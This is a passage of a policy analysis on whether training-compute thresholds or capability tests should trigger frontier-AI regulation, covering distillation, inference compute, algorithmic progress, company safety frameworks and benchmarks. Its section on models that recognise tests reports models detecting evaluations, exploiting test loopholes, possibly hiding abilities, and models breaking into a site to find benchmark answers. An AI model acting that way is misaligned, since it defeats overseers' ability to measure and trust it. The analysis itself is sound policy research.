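Fine-tuning is the easiest of these techniques to regulate when one company does all the work. The company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, below the American line, and later continue training it with another 5 × 10²⁵. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether to add the two amounts. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above the line. SB 53 and the EU's rules add the amounts together, so splitting the work no longer helps. Fine-tuning by a different company is still difficult to regulate. The EU handles it with its one-third rule, while SB 53 leaves it unclear.

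Counting every operation of fine-tuning has a cost, too. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most fine-tuning is tiny beside the original training, so Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting it only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, a figure they derive from a scaling law:

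- In the experiments behind that law, a model's loss varied by about 1 percent by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2 percent before anyone can be confident it is real.
- Loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15.
- To cut the loss by 2 percent, a developer therefore has to multiply the compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), which is about 1.144. That is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up.

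The calculation is clear, but a model's loss is a poor measure of the specific skills that worry regulators. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge an experiment in which fine-tuning with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute drastically improved a language model's performance on practical tasks. Neither a 15 percent rule nor the EU's one-third rule would have covered that fine-tuning.

Expansion saves compute because the enlarged model starts with parts that are already trained. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, models grown from a smaller one needed about half the compute to match the performance of models trained from scratch. A model that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations might then take 7.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold even after counting the smaller model's training. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend halving the threshold for expanded models, or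 cutting it to a fifth to be cautious. Much of the evidence comes from models the size of BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than anything near a legal threshold, so it is too early to write a precise reduction into law.

Developers can also combine finished models. Harned describes a system in which six openly available models build on one another's answers. Together they beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that closely tracks which answers people prefer, although each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A law that applies its threshold to each model separately would not cover the combination. A law that added up the compute of every model in a system would cover it, but would also cover any company that connects several ordinary models to handle customer service. Higher scores on a test of preferred answers are weak evidence of dangerous ability.

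### Compute spent when the model runs

Extra inference needs no additional training. The developer or a user lets the model reason longer, or write many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually match a model trained with 100 times more compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each request. Beyond that, general performance stops improving. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where using 100,000 to a million times more compute on each request can match 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

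Whether this trade-off saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. By their figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations normally needs about 10¹¹ operations to write a token, and one trained with 10²⁶ needs about 10¹². If the smaller model uses 1,000 times its usual amount to match the larger one, it needs 10¹⁴. The developer saves about 10²⁶ operations in training but uses about 10¹⁴ more on every token, so the saving lasts for about a trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A popular chatbot would use that up quickly, but somebody with a few hard problems, such as finding a flaw in a particular piece of software, never would. Extra inference is therefore a poor way for a company to keep a mass-market product out of the law, but a determined user needs relatively little compute to get more out of a model that the law doesn't cover.

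Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that spends 1,000 times its normal amount on each token would count as 10²⁶. The conversion rate differs between tasks, and they admit that the rule would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where very small models could reach the threshold. Another problem is that a developer knows its training compute before release, but users can decide later how long to run the model. If the parameters are public, the developer may never learn how long they ran it.

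Ansari therefore argues in *Beyond Training* that inference needs its own rules. Developers connect models to tools and memory, as Hooker also noted, and compress strong models until they run on ordinary computers, so Ansari concludes that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. This is a fair criticism of relying on training compute alone, but a model with more training still tends to get further with the same tools and inference time. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first filter.

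The paper rates 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting how people run models. Commercial technology is already in use for 15 of them. But Ansari finds none adequate against a government determined to run a model in secret. Users who can fine-tune a model can also remove the protections built into it. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as some proposals would require for large training runs. Inference is harder to supervise because it consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, and monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording who rented chips for a training run.

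## Does a fixed compute number stay meaningful as algorithms improve?

Even if no developer used distillation and every company counted its operations correctly, a fixed threshold would cover a different set of models each year. It becomes more over-inclusive as developers enlarge their training runs and more models cross it. It can also become more under-inclusive at the same time, because better training methods give models below the threshold abilities that only models above it used to have.

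### More models above the line

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that collects data on AI models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models this growth would push over the thresholds in law. They worked in five steps:

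1. They projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they call the weights subjective.
2. They assigned 40 percent of that computing to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assumed that the largest model each year would take between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute.
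4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of it.
5. They drew random models of each size until the compute ran out, counted those above each threshold, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times.

The table gives their median forecast of the total number of models by the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

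| End of year | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell inside the 90 percent interval. This was a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and the intervals were wide. For models above 10²³ operations in 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 and the actual count was 54.

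The forecast is probably too low, because it relies on an Epoch AI database that includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or expensive to train. Its total also doesn't correspond directly to what EU law covers. It includes models available only in China, which EU law doesn't cover, and it can leave out companies that may have legal duties because they substantially modified someone else's model.

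The early counts fit the forecast for 10²⁵. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded that threshold and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. But it rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it was tested on models whose compute was known.

The forecast for 10²⁶ is harder to check. Epoch AI lists only two models with estimates above that line, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and calls the second estimate speculative. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a separate Epoch AI forecast, projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both extrapolate from the same database.

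Both assume that developers will keep making their training runs larger, but leading developers have not always done so. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. According to the article's title, GPT-6 probably won't repeat this.

### More ability below the line

The standard estimate of how quickly training methods improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known loss on standard collections of English text. In this law, better methods act as if the developer had more parameters and more data. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the two gains multiply. For example, if better methods doubled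 effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Their result was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the yearly gain is constant, the compute needed after *t* years is:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × *g*^(−*t*)

Here *C*₀ is the compute needed at the start and *g* is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The compute requirement falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *g* years. At a threefold yearly gain, that is 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. A developer could then match a December 2026 model that took 10²⁶ operations by using 10²⁵ in early 2029. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, equivalent to 2.7-fold a year, the tenfold fall would take 2.3 years.

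Other estimates are also near threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, compares Ho and colleagues' figure with a fourfold estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate from another study. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Amodei was guessing and the two studies estimated different things. Ho and colleagues studied pre-training, while the other study estimated the computing a finished model needs to answer questions.

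Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether there is a single yearly rate. Extrapolated over about a decade, Ho and colleagues' trend implies that methods became around 22,000 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements such as better optimisers from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. These improvements accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated from other research that improvements they hadn't tested added less than another 10-fold.

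They attribute most of the remaining gain to improvements that help more as training runs grow. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If they are right, developers with small budgets have benefited much less from progress than those near the frontier, and very small training runs will take longer to produce dangerous abilities than the formula suggests.

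Gundlach and colleagues ran their scaling experiments at no more than about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³, which is still only one-hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They also left out most gains from better data and post-training, where developers have recently made much of their progress.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's objection that its method wrongly treated all labs as equally skilled at any given time. Correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Ho still guesses that progress is now about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. One reason for his guess is that improvements in data, including synthetic data, may matter more than new algorithms.

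For a legal threshold, the most relevant rate is how quickly other developers can reproduce an ability that a leading model already has. This catch-up progress, as it is usually called, can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can copy methods and distil existing models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracked the least compute any developer had used to reach each of several benchmark scores between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold on a weighted average.

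These numbers are very noisy. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and some of the estimates rested on only two or three models. Commenters on the full version of the post objected to this and pointed out that later developers may train their models to do well on the benchmarks. One of the strongest critics still expected that by September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from a year earlier, with about one-thirteenth of the compute.

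| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1 year |
| MIRI | Catch-up, overall expectation | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 9 months |

At the lower ends of all three ranges, the compute requirement roughly halves each year, so it would fall tenfold in a little over three years. Even on cautious assumptions, then, a threshold that lawmakers chose in 2023 no longer marks the same level of ability.

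Suppose a model took 10²⁵ operations to train in late 2023, enough for the EU's AI Act to presume systemic risk. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, an equally capable model would take about 3.7 × 10²³ operations in late 2026. By early 2028 it would take less than 10²³, the threshold the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest this would take longer, since it requires large gains at small scale.

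### Falling prices are a separate matter

News about AI getting cheaper often refers to the price of using a finished model, which compute thresholds don't measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, estimates efficiency gains in running models by taking the fall in prices for open-weight models and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its result for one test of graduate-level science questions as a 3.2-fold gain a year (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8). It also warns that the data cover few benchmarks, a small group of open models and a short period.

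A model can become cheaper to use while its training compute rises. If a developer halves a model's parameters and trains it on four times as many tokens, training takes twice as many operations as before, but each answer takes about half as many. A price chart would show this as progress, even though the model would be more likely to cross a compute threshold.

The cost of training falls both when methods improve and when chips become cheaper. Epoch AI's dashboard shows computing power per dollar rising by 49 percent a year since 2023. If better methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year, the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about 4.5-fold a year. A threshold in dollars therefore becomes outdated faster than one in operations, unless lawmakers keep adjusting it.

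### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on X that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he made this public because he thinks that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs barely grow.

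This is strong evidence that a frontier developer no longer needs 10²⁶ operations to produce a leading model. It also suggests that one leading company's training runs have grown much more slowly than the industry trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If training compute had grown fivefold each year from then, it would have reached about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations by March 2026, more than 25 times the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under.

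McCandlish's statement is less useful for measuring the rate of algorithmic progress. That requires the compute of two equally able models from different dates, and McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for any of them. Vladimir Nesov guessed in a LessWrong comment that the Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10²⁶ operations and several Opus models less. Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 series, and lowered that estimate after the disclosure.

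The claim also does not cover models that Anthropic has not released. The same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts that include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). SB 53's duties extend to internal use, so the compute used to train unreleased models also matters legally.

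McCandlish's figures cover only Anthropic, and he acknowledged that the company can't see its competitors' training data. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, other developers may still need more than 10²⁶ operations to train similar models, and California's threshold may work better for them than for Anthropic. He also said that relying on that threshold alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. That example is hard to verify without compute figures for the OpenAI models involved.

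### Lowering the number

To cover every model with a given dangerous ability, lawmakers have to lower the threshold as methods improve. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended cutting it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. That would offset about two years of progress if efficiency triples each year, or one year if it rises tenfold.

Lowering the threshold would further increase the number of covered models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the same cut would raise the number of covered models at the end of 2026 from 24 to 77. Some of the additional models would be old or unexceptional, and others would come from smaller companies. Covering them is easier to accept if the rule requires a short report than if it requires outside audits.

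The level of ability that warrants regulation can also change. Heim and Koessler note that regulators should raise a threshold if they learn that the models it covers pose little risk. A level of ability that was alarming in 2024 may be less alarming once defenders have equally good tools, and regulators would then waste effort by lowering the threshold to keep covering it.

### A line tied to the largest run

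Lawmakers could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix the reference point at the start of each quarter. Duties would then apply to any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. Developers would know the threshold before starting a run, which partly solves the problem with Hooker's proposal to cover the top few percent of each year's models.

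Under such a rule, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90 percent intervals range from 6 to 35. Because the median stays roughly constant, a regulator could plan its staffing around it. If the rule covered only models trained with at least about a third as much compute as the largest, the median would be 6 to 8 a year.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps up with growing runs but moves the wrong way when methods improve, because the same ability then takes less compute. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After two years the threshold is 25 times higher, and a model that was exactly at the old threshold can be matched with a ninth of its original compute. A developer could then reproduce that model with 1/225 of the compute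 needed to reach the new threshold.

If the threshold is set as a fraction of the largest training run, one inefficient developer can raise it for everyone. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A threshold at a tenth of that would be 4.6 × 10²⁵, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model that Anthropic released the same month. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, and most developers keep the size of their runs secret.

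Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on the source of the risk. If the worry is that the largest models will have new abilities, a relative threshold, which rises over time, keeps covering those models. If the worry is that more people will gain access to a known ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, a relative threshold exempts models with that ability as it spreads.

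### Scheduled review

A review lets officials correct either problem, but only if they have the evidence and the power to change the number. California requires an annual review that ends in a recommendation, while the European Commission can change its threshold but has no fixed date for considering it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, even a threshold reviewed annually can be off by up to a factor of three, before counting the time it takes to change the law.

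Estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain for lawmakers to write a fixed schedule into the statute, such as dividing the threshold by three each year. Over three years, a twofold yearly gain would justify lowering 10²⁶ to about 1.3 × 10²⁵, while a tenfold gain would justify 10²³. A schedule based on the wrong rate could leave out the models it was meant to cover or bring in hundreds of harmless ones.

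Reviewers also need information about models below the threshold for safety duties, which compute rules mostly don't collect. A basic duty to disclose training compute, starting well below that threshold, would show reviewers how capable the models just under it had become.

### Correcting the measure itself

Regulators could keep the threshold fixed and instead measure "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better methods. A model trained twice as efficiently as a reference model would have its operations counted double. Heim and Koessler think this would track risk better than raw compute but would be much harder to measure. Efficiency estimates do vary widely, so a company near the threshold could choose whichever estimate kept it below.

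Pre-training loss is easier to measure and already reflects better pre-training methods. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. Models learn to write code and solve science problems during reinforcement learning, so a model could gain dangerous skills without any change in its recorded loss.

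## Can a capability test serve as a legal trigger?

A capability test comes closer than loss to what lawmakers care about, because testers give the model tasks and record whether it can do them. Lawmakers could write such tests into a trigger in three ways:

- They could set a score on general benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as reasoning and coding, and cover every model above it.
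- They could name a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, and cover every model that has it.
- They could compare each model with the best existing ones and cover those that come close.

A capability test can measure general performance, specific dangerous abilities, or performance relative to other models. An early version of SB 1047 covered models that matched the general performance a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have achieved in 2024, but legislators dropped the clause. AI companies name specific dangerous abilities in their own safety policies. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

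*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists one definition of frontier AI that covers models able to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and another that covers models that "could possess dangerous capabilities". In law, the word "could" brings in models that nobody has tested yet, so a regulator would still need some other measure, such as compute, to decide which models to suspect of having dangerous capabilities.

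### Dangerous abilities in company policies

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and stricter controls on release. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose help such a project would otherwise need. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so help from newer models doesn't make the threshold harder to cross. This wording is from version 3.4, which took effect in July. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

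OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open new ones. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that a model reaches High for self-improvement if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

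None of these thresholds is a test score. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and AI Lab Watch points out that OpenAI's framework doesn't discuss the details of its tests. The companies judge from several kinds of evidence. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments.

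Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more exact but has still proved hard to apply. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also meets it if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which three times as much compute and three times better algorithms together act like a ninefold increase in compute. A year at twice that rate would bring the equivalent of an 81-fold (9²) increase.

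In August 2026, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's illustration, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold gain in a year, and a factor of 2 to an 81-fold gain. Ho and colleagues' interval for algorithmic progress alone is 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, so nobody can measure the total precisely enough to tell the two apart. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

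On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second a single model. A law that used this threshold would have to specify whether it applies to a company's overall progress or to a single model. A regulator would also need access to the company's forecasts, which METR lists among the material it couldn't discuss publicly because of Anthropic's redactions.

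### A single number for capability

A general score avoids some of this argument, because anyone with the formula can compute it. The best-developed example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks. Any one benchmark eventually stops being useful, because the best models get nearly everything right. The index is meant to stay useful by linking old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both.

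The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. A third number, *a*, describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is then:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steep curve (*a* = 0.2), a model at 130 should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 88 percent and one at 160 should score 98 percent. Above 160, the benchmark can barely distinguish one model from another. Epoch AI describes this by saying that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly. If *a* is 0.05, the same three models should score 38, 62 and 73 percent, so the benchmark separates models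 less sharply but over a wider range.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural units. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to a version of GPT-5, according to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong. A legislature could cover every model above 150, but as methods improved, that threshold would cover more and more ordinary models, as SB 1047's performance clause would have.

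The post mainly objects that a single scale hides differences between skills. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, and Epoch AI itself has found that models differ in more than their overall level. The post therefore fits four separate skill scales. Two models with the same index score could differ greatly at hacking, and a cyber rule should treat them differently. A model built for biology could score very low on the index and still be dangerous.

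There are practical obstacles too. In comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff acknowledge that they concentrate on frontier models and have patchier results for smaller ones, the models a regulator would have to check near a low threshold. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers still need to build a way to make scores properly comparable. Anthropic has its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and hugobowne notes in *Epoch AI* that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A law would have to name one index, one set of benchmarks and one body to maintain it. Even then, new results could push an unchanged model over the threshold, because the method estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together.

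### A comparison with last year's best

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses a relative test, defining frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues chose this definition because capabilities relate more directly to risk than compute or spending does. They compare it with a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a model is at the frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

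The 12-month delay solves part of the problem with Hooker's proposal to cover the top few percent of each year's models. Under the Forum's definition, the standard for a model due out next June is the best model in wide use this June. A developer can look up that model's scores before training its own, and competitors' later surprise releases won't change the standard. The definition also refers only to deployed models, whereas "state of the art" could include stronger models that companies keep in-house and outsiders can't test.

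Brundage and colleagues point out problems with their own definition. They expect it to cover very few systems if AI progress slows and many if it speeds up. The effect of a slowdown is less certain, because it would also give weaker developers time to catch up. A definition based on general benchmarks also misses a system that is dangerous in one field but poor at everything else. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks and letting technically skilled officials grant exemptions quickly.

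A relative capability test, like a relative compute threshold, would stop covering a known dangerous ability as it spread to models behind the frontier.

Anthropic has begun comparing models where it can no longer apply an absolute threshold with confidence. In February 2026, it acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It had already committed, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

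### Why test ability at all?

Bommasani and colleagues describe any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure. A capability test is a better match for what deserves scrutiny, since people can only misuse an ability that the model has.

A capability test would also apply whether the developer produced the ability by distillation, by expansion or through unusually good algorithms. It would cover the leading Claude models that fall below California's compute threshold, if they have the ability in question. It would leave out an old model that took a lot of compute but whose abilities are no longer special. Lawmakers wouldn't have to lower a compute threshold every year to keep up with better training methods.

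Tests for a specific ability can also cover small, specialised models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs. When researchers set it to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Models like MegaSyn take so little compute to train that a compute threshold low enough to cover them would also cover almost every other model.

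The strongest argument against using a capability test as a legal trigger is that testers find only what they look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities can't address unknown ways of failing, so it proposes compute as the main trigger. It would keep capability tests mainly to help decide where to set the compute threshold. The objection is serious for tests of specific abilities but weaker for general benchmarks, which can show that a model is unusually strong before anyone knows what it might do.

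### Bringing out the model's full ability

A test result depends on how well testers elicit the model's abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts at a task. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models.

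The number of attempts can change a result completely. If a model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^*N*:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent |
| 50 | 92 percent |

An attacker can benefit from repeated attempts whenever success is easy to recognise, such as when a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't. A statute that covered models able to "solve half the tasks" would therefore mean little unless it also fixed the number of attempts, the tools available and the time allowed.

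Showing that a model has an ability is also much easier than showing that it lacks one. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, someone who tried another 100 times would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that the testers used the best possible method, and an attacker may think of a better one.

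Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI used the same standard for Astra. A law could copy this standard by covering every model whose developer can't show that it lacks the ability. That would be cautious, but as tests became less able to rule the ability out, the law would cover more models even if they were no more dangerous.

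### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

Benchmark scores become less informative as benchmarks age. If every leading model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, it can't distinguish between them, and a law that named it would need a new test. Legislators can't replace benchmarks as quickly as researchers do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that models sometimes train on data that includes the benchmark's questions, which raises their scores without making them more capable. *AI Measurement Science* makes the more basic criticism that people often design benchmarks without formal concepts of validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to) or reliability (whether it gives the same result twice).

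Once duties depend on a score, developers also have a reason to influence it. They could train a model to do slightly worse on a known test while leaving its real abilities almost unchanged.

One defence is to keep the test questions secret, as the US government does with its classified cyber benchmarks. But developers then can't run the test themselves to find out whether a law applies to them.

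*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports using compute as an imperfect indicator for now, because benchmarks saturate, go out of date and lack standard methods, and so provide too little legal certainty. But it also asks for a capability-based option alongside compute. Annex XIII of the AI Act already lists benchmarks among the criteria for designating a model, but leaves the choice of test to officials.

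### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. Testers can rarely observe such a model when it isn't considering this possibility, so they have to argue that it would behave the same way then. The finding doesn't show that the model held back in those cases.

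Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment that models may recognize they are being tested more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities. Models can also cheat to score higher. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they were looking for the answers to a benchmark, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

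If a model cheats on a capability test, its inflated score may bring its developer under the law unnecessarily, so the developer has a strong incentive to investigate and correct the score. The developer has less incentive to investigate when a model underperforms, because the low score keeps the developer outside the law. A regulator would therefore need to examine scores just below the threshold more closely than those above it.

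### The uncertainty inside a compute count

Many of these objections also apply to compute, though less visibly. A developer can count training operations to within about 30 percent, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds* estimates that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. When a developer finishes training a model with 10²⁵ operations, nobody knows whether later work will make it comparable to one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁶. That sixfold range limits how well lawmakers can infer the model's abilities from the count.

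The article concludes from this that regulators could leave a safety buffer by setting a threshold below the level that worries them. To allow for a 5- to 30-fold gain, a legislature concerned about models equivalent to 10²⁶ operations would need a threshold between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵. Elicitation also affects compute rules, because whoever chose the threshold relied on tests to judge what models of that size could do.

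Both kinds of trigger are uncertain, but they aren't equal for legal purposes. Engineers working from the same records will calculate nearly the same compute total, whereas two teams of testers may reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer can challenge either conclusion in court. A legislature that chooses compute makes the uncertain judgement once, when it sets the number, while a capability trigger requires testers to make that judgement again for every model.

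### What the statute would have to settle

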